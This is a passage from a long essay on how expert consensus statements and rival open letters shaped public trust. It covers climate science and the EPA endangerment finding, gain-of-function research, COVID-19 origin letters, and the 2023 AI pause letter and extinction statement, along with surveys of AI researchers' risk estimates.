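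Russell's team also tested whether Jones's group could have manipulated the temperature record by withholding data. The reviewers downloaded the readings from public sources, wrote their own program in less than two days, and got much the same curve. The physicist Richard Muller, who had criticised climate scientists, made a more thorough check, partly funded by a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch. His group's results also matched the existing records, and in 2012 he called himself a converted sceptic. Anthony Watts, who runs the sceptical website Watts Up With That?, had promised in advance to accept whatever Muller found, but he rejected the results when they came out, objecting to the methods.

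The inquiries did not undo the damage among people who already distrusted the scientists. In surveys by Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues, the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 per cent in 2008 to 57 per cent in early 2010. A recession probably explains part of the fall, but the researchers found that the emails had also reduced trust in scientists, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualist views.

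Courts reacted differently. In December 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally determined that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which gave it a basis for regulating emissions. This "endangerment finding" relied heavily on assessments by the IPCC, the US government's own climate programme and the National Academies. States and companies challenged it, some citing the emails. In June 2012 three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, one of them a Reagan appointee, unanimously upheld it. They saw nothing improper in the EPA's use of the assessments, and wrote that the agency did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it faced a scientific question.

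### The Department of Energy report

Seitz and Watts were outsiders, but on 29 July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a rival to the assessments, a review of the effects of greenhouse gases on the American climate. Chris Wright, the energy secretary and a former head of a fracking company, had chosen five known critics of mainstream climate science to write it: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that the damage would be smaller than most economists and scientists believed and that drastic cuts in emissions might do more harm than good. The EPA cited their work the day it was published, in a proposal to revoke the endangerment finding.

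The group's five members had real credentials. Christy and Spencer had built a satellite temperature record, and Francis Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, a lawyer's blog post in favour of revoking the finding, ranks all five among the top people in the field. But the group lacked a procedure. A single official had picked all its members for views they were known to share, and they had worked for a few months without public meetings.

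Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, both climate scientists, organised more than 85 colleagues to write a reply of over 400 pages that went through the report claim by claim. Some contributors said that the five had misrepresented their papers. Readers could compare the two documents, but few would read either in full. The National Academies also carried out a new assessment, which they paid for themselves so that no agency or donor could control it. In September a committee led by the biologist Shirley Tilghman concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate, that the evidence for it was now stronger, and that harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute". The Republican chairman of the House oversight committee accused the Academies of a partisan act and looked into who had taken part, much as Senator Dodd had looked into who collected Pauling's signatures.

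Two environmental groups sued over how Wright had set up the panel, and he disbanded it that September. A federal court later ruled that the department had broken the law on open advisory committees. The EPA revoked the endangerment finding anyway in February 2026. According to a motion quoted by Menton, from the states, cities and campaign groups challenging the decision, the agency stopped relying on the five authors' report and substituted a new analysis. That analysis supports a claim that limits on vehicle emissions would be futile. The agency's main argument is legal, that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to regulate vehicles because of global climate change.

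Before the EPA made that decision, the administration had dismissed the several hundred volunteers who were writing the next national climate assessment, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the US to leave the IPCC. By September, the EPA had weakened its standards for vehicles and was doing the same for power plants, according to *Trump’s EPA Rolled Back the ‘Endangerment Finding.’ We’re Taking Them to Court* (2026) by Earthjustice, a legal group involved in the case. The appeals court has been slow to schedule the main arguments. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026) describes an April order that put off any schedule, and in mid-August *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026) complained that there was still none.

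The assessments no longer guide the executive branch of the country that once did most to support them, but they kept some authority. Officials who wanted to revoke the finding had commissioned a rival scientific report, yet they preferred not to rely on it when they had to defend their decision in court. The report came from a group with no known rules for membership or dissent, which made it a liability there regardless of the members' expertise.

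### Telling people that scientists agree

Advocates of consensus statements hope to reach voters as well as judges. Lynas and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which only 27 per cent of American adults thought that almost all scientists attributed climate change to human activity. In a 2015 study, the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues asked 1,104 Americans to estimate the level of agreement among climate scientists, showed most of them a message that 97 per cent of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change was happening, and then asked again. The estimates rose by about 13 percentage points. The researchers called perceived agreement a "gateway belief". They argued that people who raise their estimate become surer that climate change is real, human-caused and worrying, which makes them more willing to support public action.

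Dan Kahan, whose experiment on the credentials of climate experts appears above, reanalysed the data in 2017. He pointed out that people who saw the message differed from the control group in their estimates of what scientists thought, but not significantly in their own beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The evidence for the gateway came from a statistical model in which changes in one answer went along with changes in the next, and that pattern can appear even when the message did not cause the later changes. Van der Linden and his colleagues replied that the control group, about a tenth of the sample, was too small to reveal modest effects. In 2019 they repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans. The message again moved estimates of agreement by about 16 points and the other answers only slightly.

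Bojana Većkalov and colleagues published the largest test in 2024, with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Some participants read the 97 per cent message, and others also read that 88 per cent of climate scientists regard climate change as a crisis. The ordinary message made estimates of scientific agreement more accurate by 0.47 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. That would put the average person who read it ahead of about 68 per cent of those who did not. The message raised belief in climate change and its human cause by 0.06 to 0.10 of a standard deviation, which would put the average reader ahead of only 52 to 54 per cent. The effect on worry was 0.05 and statistically uncertain. The message had no direct effect on support for public action, and adding the crisis statement did not help.

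These results fit the division between facts and policy better than they fit the idea of a gateway. People correct a mistaken belief about scientists fairly readily, a few then change their view of the climate, and hardly any change their view of what the government should do. The participants were online volunteers who answered straight after reading, so the effects outside an experiment are probably even smaller.

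Kahan objected more broadly that the message was not new. Campaigners had publicised the consensus since at least 2006, when Al Gore used Oreskes's study in his film *An Inconvenient Truth*, and Democrats and Republicans moved further apart over the same period. He thinks many people answer questions about climate change in a way that shows which side they are on, and that repeating the figure in a political campaign can make it another sign of allegiance. The 27-country study counts against the idea that the message drives people apart, because the message worked better on people with right-wing views or little trust in climate scientists, who had started with lower estimates. But its participants read a neutral sentence on a researcher's screen, not a message from Obama or Gore. In a polarised country, reporting the consensus seems to correct factual errors when a neutral party does it,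 but to be much less effective when a politician does.

### Doctors and the ozone layer

Telling people that experts agree has changed what they do on a question less tied to party. During the pandemic, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 90 per cent trusted the vaccines against COVID-19. Members of the public most often guessed 50 per cent. The researchers gave the real figure to a random part of a representative sample of 2,101 people. Vaccination in that group rose by about four percentage points and was still higher nine months later. Vaccines were controversial in the Czech Republic, but they did not divide the main parties as climate change divides American ones. Acting on the doctors' view was also much easier, because people could get vaccinated in an afternoon for free and already knew a doctor.

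Scientists followed a similar procedure in warning about the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1987 the Reagan administration signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases, and in March 1988 the Senate approved it by 83 votes to none. The next day a panel of more than a hundred scientists convened by NASA reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of the gases, had told senators earlier that month that it saw no need for a complete phase-out, but it announced one within ten days of the report.

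The ozone and climate debates differed in their economics as well as their party politics. A handful of companies made the ozone-depleting gases, and DuPont expected to sell the substitutes, while nearly the whole economy ran on fossil fuels. The scientific procedure was much the same, and Robert Watson, the atmospheric chemist who had led the ozone panel, became chairman of the IPCC in 1997. In 2001 a lobbyist for ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the US could have him replaced. The Bush administration backed another candidate, and Watson lost the vote in April 2002.

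## Rival letters on virus research and the pandemic, 2014–2025

Nearly all specialists agree about the cause of global warming. But in the disputes over research on dangerous viruses, and later over COVID-19, well-qualified people signed opposing letters, and the public could no longer judge whom to believe by looking at who had signed.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or improves one it already has. Such changes often happen in nature too, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* explains, and most of the laboratory work is harmless. The dispute is about the small part in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. They want to learn which changes in a wild virus should alarm the people who watch for outbreaks. Critics fear that an accident could start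 a pandemic, or that published results could help someone start one on purpose.

The argument became public in late 2011, after teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air. In January 2012 they and other flu researchers, 39 in all, announced a voluntary pause, much as Berg and his colleagues had in 1974. *Fauci hearing fact-check* (Gounder, 2026) quotes a 2012 article by Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had helped pay for the research. Fauci commended the pause but argued that the benefits of the experiments outweighed the risks. The researchers ended the pause themselves a year later.

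### Two statements in July 2014

In the summer of 2014 American government laboratories admitted to a series of accidents. Staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom, and a dangerous bird flu contaminated a sample of a milder one. On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group (2014), 18 people including epidemiologists, lawyers and a Nobel laureate, called for scientists to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. They suggested a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point.

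Few of the signers did such experiments, so they could claim independence as well as expert knowledge. But Avian Flu Diary (2014), a blog, noted that the statement appeared a day after the NIH decided to release 11 members of its biosecurity advisory board, and that several former board members had signed it. Opponents could attribute the statement to resentment, while supporters could answer that the government had just removed its more cautious advisers.

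A reply, Scientists for Science, came within weeks. According to a listener's notes posted beneath its text, the virologist Vincent Racaniello had suggested a reply on his podcast because he thought the Cambridge signers would dominate any new Asilomar conference. CIDRAP counted 36 initial signatories in *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*, including the two researchers most prominently associated with the disputed work. The signatories' main argument was that funders and safety committees already examined every experiment on dangerous pathogens, whereas the biologists of 1975 had started with no rules. They also doubted that anyone could weigh risks against benefits accurately, because the benefits of research are often unexpected. They knew the laboratories first-hand and had a direct interest in keeping them open.

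The Cambridge signers wrote that accidents with regulated pathogens were happening "over twice a week" in American laboratories. Racaniello called this a misrepresentation. Official figures partly support both sides. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported 727 thefts, losses or releases, about two a week, but only 11 people caught an infection and none passed it on.

The estimates of the risk of a catastrophe were much further apart. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, both Cambridge signers, multiplied past rates of infection among laboratory staff by the chance that one infected person would set off a wider outbreak. They put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent for each year that one laboratory did this work. Fouchier reduced the risk further for his own laboratory's precautions, such as vaccinating the staff, and concluded that a pandemic would happen less than once in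 33 billion years. The lower Cambridge figure means once in 10,000 years, so the two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Even a reader with no knowledge of virology could see that they diverged over how Fouchier counted the precautions. He multiplied their effects together, which works only if the precautions fail independently, and a badly run laboratory is likely to neglect several at once.

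The two camps overlapped. The Columbia virologist Ian Lipkin signed both statements. In *Talking Points* (2014), he told the advisory board that he had done so because "neither was ideal" and he saw merits in both. Michael Imperiale, one of the original Cambridge 18, also signed both. In NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), he and a co-author who had signed only the Cambridge statement wrote that neither of them had ever supported a moratorium, so signing that statement did not always mean supporting a halt.

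### The funding pause

On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The Cambridge signers got the halt and formal risk assessment they had asked for, and Scientists for Science got public meetings at the National Academies, one of the neutral hosts it had proposed. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, whose firm did the assessment, called for more basic research on laboratory accidents. This suggests that both sides had little data to support their calculations.

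According to Gounder, the NIH sent 18 letters to 14 universities telling researchers to stop, but the Congressional Research Service could not determine years later which of the 36 projects first identified had paused. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services set up its own review for the riskiest projects. Only four projects reached that review in the next seven and a half years. Three went ahead with changes, and the department declined to fund the fourth. In 2019 Lipsitch and Inglesby complained in the *Washington Post* that the department had approved flu experiments without telling the public who had reviewed them or why.

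Neither side could honestly say that scientists agreed, and officials did not have to choose between the two lists of signatories. They used a procedure instead but kept most of it from the public, so outsiders had little reason to trust it.

### The Lancet statement

On 18 February 2020, a week after the World Health Organization (WHO) named COVID-19, *The Lancet* published a letter from 27 scientists, *Statement in support of the scientists, public health professionals, and medical professionals* (Calisher, Carroll and colleagues, 2020). They praised their Chinese colleagues and condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They cited studies of the virus's genome and ended with the words "We declare no competing interests."

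The wording conflated two ideas, since a virus that researchers had collected from a bat and accidentally let escape would still have come from wildlife. Studies of the genome were evidence against deliberate construction but had much less bearing on such an accident. Specialists had already discussed a laboratory origin in private. *Breaking Trust*, a review of failures in pandemic communication, describes a meeting on 1 February at which scientists raised it with Fauci, and criticises him for then presenting only one explanation to the public.

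Peter Daszak, who had organised the Lancet letter, was president of EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studies diseases passing from animals to people. The group had worked for years with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to Gounder, EcoHealth received about $3.75 million over five years from one NIH grant and passed $598,611 of it to the institute. If the virus had escaped from the institute, Daszak's organisation would have funded and worked with the laboratory responsible.

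Daszak's emails became public through records requests by a campaign group. In one of 6 February 2020, released as *A Statement in support of the scientists, public health and medical professionals* (2021), he told six scientists that rumours were targeting people "with whom we've collaborated for many years", and invited them to sign the letter. The version published in *The Lancet* did not include that explanation. U.S. Right to Know's *Update 2.15.21* (2021) quotes Daszak as wanting the text to look like "simply a letter from leading scientists", with no sign that it came from one organisation. Linda Saif, a virologist, asked whether they should add evidence that the virus was not made in a laboratory, but Daszak preferred "a broad statement". He also told Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist who had collaborated with the Wuhan institute, that he did not need to sign, and Baric's name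 is not on the letter.

At least four other signers had links to EcoHealth. Rita Colwell and James Hughes were on its board, Hume Field advised it, and William Karesh was its executive vice-president. The February draft gave Karesh's EcoHealth title, but the published letter listed him under a working group of the World Organization for Animal Health and mentioned EcoHealth only in Daszak's entry.

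In June 2021 *The Lancet* published an addendum to the letter (Times Higher Education, *Under-fire Lancet admits conflict of interest on lab-leak letter*, 2021). The journal had invited all 27 signers to reconsider their declarations of interest, and it printed a long new declaration from Daszak. This described his group's work on bat coronaviruses in China, including making a few recombinant ones, but did not name the Wuhan institute. Daszak also withdrew from the journal's inquiry into the pandemic's origins, which he had chaired. In July, 24 of the original signers signed a new letter that was softer about the virus's origin (Washington Examiner, *Daszak and scientists stand by Lancet letter condemning Wuhan lab ‘conspiracy theories’*, 2021).

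None of this is evidence that the virus came from a laboratory, and Daszak may well have believed every word he wrote. Few people outside China knew as much about the Wuhan institute's work, so he could have spoken honestly as an expert by describing that work, declaring his stake in it and letting readers discount what he said. Instead he chose to present a group of apparently disinterested scientists, and the emails exposed the pretence. This also damaged the credibility of the other signers, most of whom had no known tie to EcoHealth, and of the genome studies they had cited, which did not depend on Daszak.

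### What scientists know about the origin

The strongest challenge to the Lancet statement was a letter that made a more limited claim. In May 2021, 18 scientists argued in *Science*, in *Investigate the origins of COVID-19* (Bloom, Chan and colleagues, 2021), that an accidental release and a natural spillover from animals "both remain viable". They noted that a joint study by WHO and China had called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" in a report that gave it four of 313 pages, and they asked for an inquiry with independent oversight and open records. Baric signed this time, as did Lipsitch and David Relman from the Cambridge group. Jesse Bloom, one of the organisers, said in an interview for Fred Hutch's *Understanding the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021) that the signatories took no position on which explanation was likelier.

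Readers could check the page count themselves, and the signers offered no opinion about the virus that readers had to trust. According to Stanford Magazine's *All Right Now* (2021), the letter led to a presidential statement, calls for a congressional investigation and at least hundreds of articles.

Since then the evidence has moved towards an animal origin without settling the question. Michael Worobey, who had signed the *Science* letter, later mapped the earliest known cases. They clustered around a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals, and in 2022 he estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of this happening by coincidence if the virus had come from a laboratory. That estimate is only as reliable as the list of early cases, which some critics think officials compiled by looking hardest near the market. A 2024 study found genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible animals in the same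 part of the market. Nobody has found an infected animal there, or an animal virus close enough to be the direct ancestor.

A panel of 27 experts convened by WHO (2025) spent more than three years studying how the pandemic began and concluded that the weight of available evidence suggested spillover, directly from bats or through another animal. They could not exclude a laboratory accident. China had not handed over hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale, or information about the safety of Wuhan's laboratories. Twenty-three of the 27 restated this position in *Nature*, and the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins* reproduces part of their statement. Some American intelligence agencies lean towards a laboratory accident with low or moderate confidence, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), while virologists who study the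 origins of pandemics are much less divided.

The US government has claimed much more than the evidence supports. The White House's web page *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19". According to IANS's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026), Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, released documents in June 2026 that she said showed Fauci had influenced the agencies' assessments. Even if she is right, that would be a reason to discount those assessments but would not show where the virus came from.

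### The protest letter

In the spring of 2020 health experts told Americans to avoid crowds, so many people missed funerals. In late May a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, and huge protests followed. Infectious-disease specialists at the University of Washington drafted an open letter about the protests, and nearly 1,300 health professionals and others signed it. They wrote that they did "not condemn these gatherings as risky for COVID-19 transmission" and supported them as vital to public health. They added that this did not mean they approved of all gatherings, particularly protests against stay-at-home orders.

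The signers argued that racism also kills. Black Americans were dying of COVID-19 at a much higher rate than white Americans, and the signers saw the protests as an attempt to remove one of the causes. They acknowledged that protesters could catch the virus, recommended masks and distance, and asked the police not to use tear gas, which makes people cough.

Critics answered that a virus spreads the same way whatever a crowd believes. Epidemiologists can estimate how many infections a march will cause, but their expertise gives them no greater say than other citizens in whether the march is worth those infections when a father's funeral was not. The signers could have given their estimate as experts and their support for the protests as citizens. By combining the two, they gave people who disliked the protests a reason to suspect that the earlier advice had also depended on whom the experts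 approved of.

Economists who compared American cities that summer found no sign that the protests sped up the epidemic, partly because other residents stayed at home more. The marches may therefore have been safer than many people feared, and if so, outdoor protests against lockdowns probably were too. Surveys later recorded a fall in trust in scientists, steepest among Republicans, but nobody can separate this letter's effect from that of other events, such as *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden that October.

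### Great Barrington and John Snow

On 4 October 2020, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard published the Great Barrington Declaration. They argued that lockdowns were doing serious harm, including missed cancer screening, fewer childhood vaccinations and lost schooling, and that the poor and the young bore most of it. Because the risk of death from COVID-19 was more than a thousand times higher for the old and infirm than for the young, they proposed "focused protection", which meant shielding the vulnerable while everyone else resumed normal life and built up immunity by catching the virus.

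Ten days later a rival group published the John Snow Memorandum in *The Lancet*, named after the doctor who traced a London cholera outbreak to a water pump in 1854. They accepted that lockdowns had done harm, but called the Declaration's plan "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". They argued that nobody knew how long immunity after infection would last, that younger people could suffer lasting illness, and that the vulnerable made up as much as 30 per cent of the population in some regions.

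Much of the disagreement was about whether shielding could work. A common estimate at the time was that the epidemic would recede once about 60 per cent of people were immune. If 30 per cent of the population were shielded, 60 out of every 70 other people, or 86 per cent, would have to catch the virus. If only Americans aged 65 or older, one in six, were shielded, the figure would be 72 per cent. In either case, tens of millions of people would have to avoid a virus spreading freely among their relatives and carers. The Declaration's authors could reply that lockdowns had not kept the virus out of nursing homes either.

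Later events vindicated neither side completely. Britain approved the first thoroughly tested vaccine on 2 December, less than two months after the Declaration, which greatly weakened the case for letting people acquire immunity by falling ill. But the Declaration was right about the harm to schoolchildren, who lost a great deal of learning where schools stayed shut for long.

The signature counts did not resolve this. The Declaration collected more than 900,000 signatures, mostly from members of the public. About 16,000 signers described themselves as medical or public health scientists, and reporters found a "Dr Johnny Bananas" among them. About 6,900 scientists and health workers signed the Memorandum, whose title claimed a "scientific consensus". Most epidemiologists probably did agree with it, but nobody had counted them. In 2022 John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist and critic of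 lockdowns, found that a little under half of the leading signers on each side were among the world's most-cited scientists, so a layperson could not have used credentials to choose between the two sides.

So people looked at who the Declaration's supporters were. Critics pointed out that a free-market think tank, the American Institute for Economic Research, had hosted the three scientists who wrote the Declaration, and that officials in the Trump administration had welcomed them the next day. The three said that nobody had paid them, and the Declaration described them as coming "from both the left and right". On 8 October Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, wrote to Fauci about "three fringe epidemiologists" and called for a "quick and devastating published take down" of their premises. Scientists did publish detailed objections to the Declaration's content. But after Collins's email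 became public in December 2021, the three could present themselves as victims of an establishment that had decided against them in advance. In March 2025 the Senate confirmed Bhattacharya in Collins's old job by 53 votes to 47.

### The 2025 order and the ban

On 5 May 2025, a day before a stricter policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Bhattacharya told reporters in the Oval Office that with the order "the public can say 'no, don't take this risk'" (*Reason*, 2025). In 1975 Senator Kennedy had wanted the public to have that power, but here the president was using it on the public's behalf. The order called for a permanent policy within 120 days, but by mid-September the administration had not produced one, and *Reason* found signs that the NIH was still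 funding risky work on viruses.

The new rules, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), finally appeared on 28 July 2026. They forbid federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home or abroad. Projects that might fall into that category need approval from an independent, government-wide review body. Cobb (2026), writing for a federation of scientific societies in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that officials must now judge research by its possible consequences, whereas earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. Infectious-disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warned that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak. Scientists for Science made much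 the same argument in 2014.

The Cambridge signers had asked for a halt until somebody had measured the risk. Twelve years later, an administration that had already declared the laboratory leak the true origin of COVID-19 announced a ban. The day after the announcement, Senator Rand Paul questioned Fauci at a hearing and named Relman and another Cambridge signer, Richard Ebright, as scientists who opposed such experiments. Paul quoted Relman as opposing the creation of novel, dangerous pathogens without a strong public health reason. Gounder points out that Paul left out the next sentence, in which Relman accepted laboratory research on dangerous germs, particularly those that already occur in the wild.

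## The AI pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

The biologists of 1974 and the flu researchers of 2012 paused their own experiments. In March 2023 thousands of people signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, but few of them worked on the systems they wanted to pause. Two months later the heads of the companies building those systems signed a much shorter statement that did not call for a pause.

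### A second Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, organised the pause letter. In January 2017 it had invited more than a hundred researchers, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar, a name already associated with the 1970s pause in recombinant DNA research. They drew up 23 Asilomar AI Principles, keeping only those that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. The principles were signed by 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people. The speakers included Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks.

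Under the principles, developers were supposed to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and to manage advanced AI with care that matched its importance. But the participants did not rank experiments by danger or postpone any, which was most of what the biologists had done in 1974 and 1975. If a company endorsed the principle against racing and then raced, nobody could have said at what point it had broken its commitment.

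### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market, on 14 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included every major developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The rules were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is close to the standard that the Cambridge review board had applied to recombinant DNA.

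The letter drew on research papers and the companies' own statements. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of computing power. The letter responded, "We agree. That point is now." An admission is more persuasive when it goes against the speaker's interest, but OpenAI had conceded only that such a point might come.

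The drafters also claimed to speak for the public. They wrote that decisions about automating jobs or building minds that might replace humans "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", much as Senator Kennedy had objected to biologists making public policy in private. But the drafters were not elected either. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several campaign groups. Everyone else learned of the letter when the institute asked them to sign.

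Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The total later reached 31,810. Someone had shared the letter on social media before the Future of Life Institute was ready, and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed, among them Xi Jinping and LeCun. The institute now checks every signer's email address, and marks a signature as verified only if it has contacted the person or found a public declaration.

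Even the real signatures are hard to interpret. In interviews and questionnaires, 37 of the expert signers explained why they had signed. All thought companies were developing and releasing advanced AI too fast. Many neither expected nor wanted a pause, and extinction was not their main worry. So the number of signatures is a better guide to how many people disliked the pace than to how many supported the pause the letter requested.

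When sceptics asked whether there was a precedent, the institute pointed to Asilomar in 1975. But that pause worked because Berg and his co-signers could stop their own experiments, and most other laboratories depended on funders who took the same view. AI companies paid for their own training runs, and few of the people asking for the pause could have carried it out. A footnote in the letter also lists human cloning, the editing of human embryos, gain-of-function research and eugenics as cases in which society had called a halt. Two of these are weak precedents. He Jiankui ignored the appeals against editing embryos, and the American pause on gain-of-function experiments covered only new federal funding and ended after three years.

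No leading company paused. In April Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the letter lacked technical detail, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. A promise to pause for six months might therefore have changed OpenAI's plans little, but outsiders could have held the company to it.

### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. Its signers declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that a list of 30 possible measures would have diluted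 the message and that the short text could unite people who disagreed about specific risks and remedies.

The Center circulated the text privately, first to a few well-known scientists and then inside the companies. It confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which made fake signatures less likely. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, all signed, although none of them had signed the pause letter, most likely because that letter would have stopped work on their next products, while the statement required nothing of them. The statement also let them say openly what, according to Hendrycks, some executives had been saying in private, and he called it a "coming-out". The Future of Life Institute believed that the companies would welcome a pause that bound all of them, but none of the three offered, when they signed, to stop if the others did.

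Unlike the geneticists' warning about mosquitoes, the extinction statement is almost entirely a judgement about priorities. It implies a risk of extinction without estimating it, so someone who put the chance at 1 per cent could sign next to someone who put it at 80. That is how the Center for AI Safety got so many signatures, but it also means that the signatures are not evidence of how large the danger is. In a newsletter about a broader call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, the Center wrote that it had meant the 2023 statement to establish a consensus about the risks.

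The extinction statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war gave readers a sense of how large the danger might be. Everyone had just lived through a pandemic, and governments already had treaties and agencies for both dangers. A week earlier, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international AI agency similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities. But physicists had measured nuclear explosions and epidemiologists had studied many pandemics, while the AI forecast lacked comparable evidence because it depended on reasoning about systems that nobody had built.

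Other people soon turned the comparison of priorities into a comparison of dangers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) has the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim that was not in the statement people signed. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told reporters that scientists had declared AI a threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war". President Obama's account had similarly stretched the 97 per cent figure by adding the word "dangerous".

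The signers did not mention climate change. Some supporters said online that week that this was wise, because the comparison would have drawn attacks from both the American left and right.

In the press release, Hendrycks said that people should be having the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed. Those conversations were mostly secret, and the officials who heard about them mostly ignored them. The release also quotes Oppenheimer, who in 1945 had joined others in saying that they had no special competence in politics.

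### Prizes, citations and makers

The Center's press release lists the signers' credentials at length. The signers included three Turing Award winners, the two most-cited computer scientists and the researchers who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. These credentials are good evidence that the signers understood how AI systems work, and they made the concern harder to dismiss as science fiction.

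The list also appeals to maker's responsibility, since it names the scientists behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo and "every version of GPT". Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely, fitted this basis best. The executives fitted it worst, because they were still building the technology and, as Roose observed, in many cases racing to build it faster than their competitors. They could reply that someone less careful would otherwise take the lead, which may be true, but every competitor can make the same argument.

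The Center also claimed agreement, calling the signers a "historic coalition" in its release and listing philosophers, economists, climate scientists and experts on pandemics and nuclear technology. By Goldman's reasoning about disciples, any climate scientist who signed because Hinton was worried added little to Hinton's word. The AI researchers' signatures carry more weight, so it is more useful to ask how many of their colleagues agreed with them.

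### How far AI researchers agree

Neither LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, nor Meta's other leaders signed. He argued that intelligent machines would have no desire to dominate people or preserve themselves unless engineers gave them one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as less than 0.01 per cent, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for Hinton, 20 for Bengio, more than 80 for Hendrycks and 99.9 for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These people did not all mean the same thing by catastrophe, but that explains only part of the difference. LeCun also had an interest in the outcome, because Meta gave its models away and licensing rules might have stopped it. Anyone who discounts Altman's opinion because of his job should discount LeCun's too.

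The best evidence on ordinary researchers comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could find who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 for taking part, and described the subject vaguely to avoid attracting only people with strong views on risk. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) replied. Each answered one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

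| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 per cent of answers to the question in the top row ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

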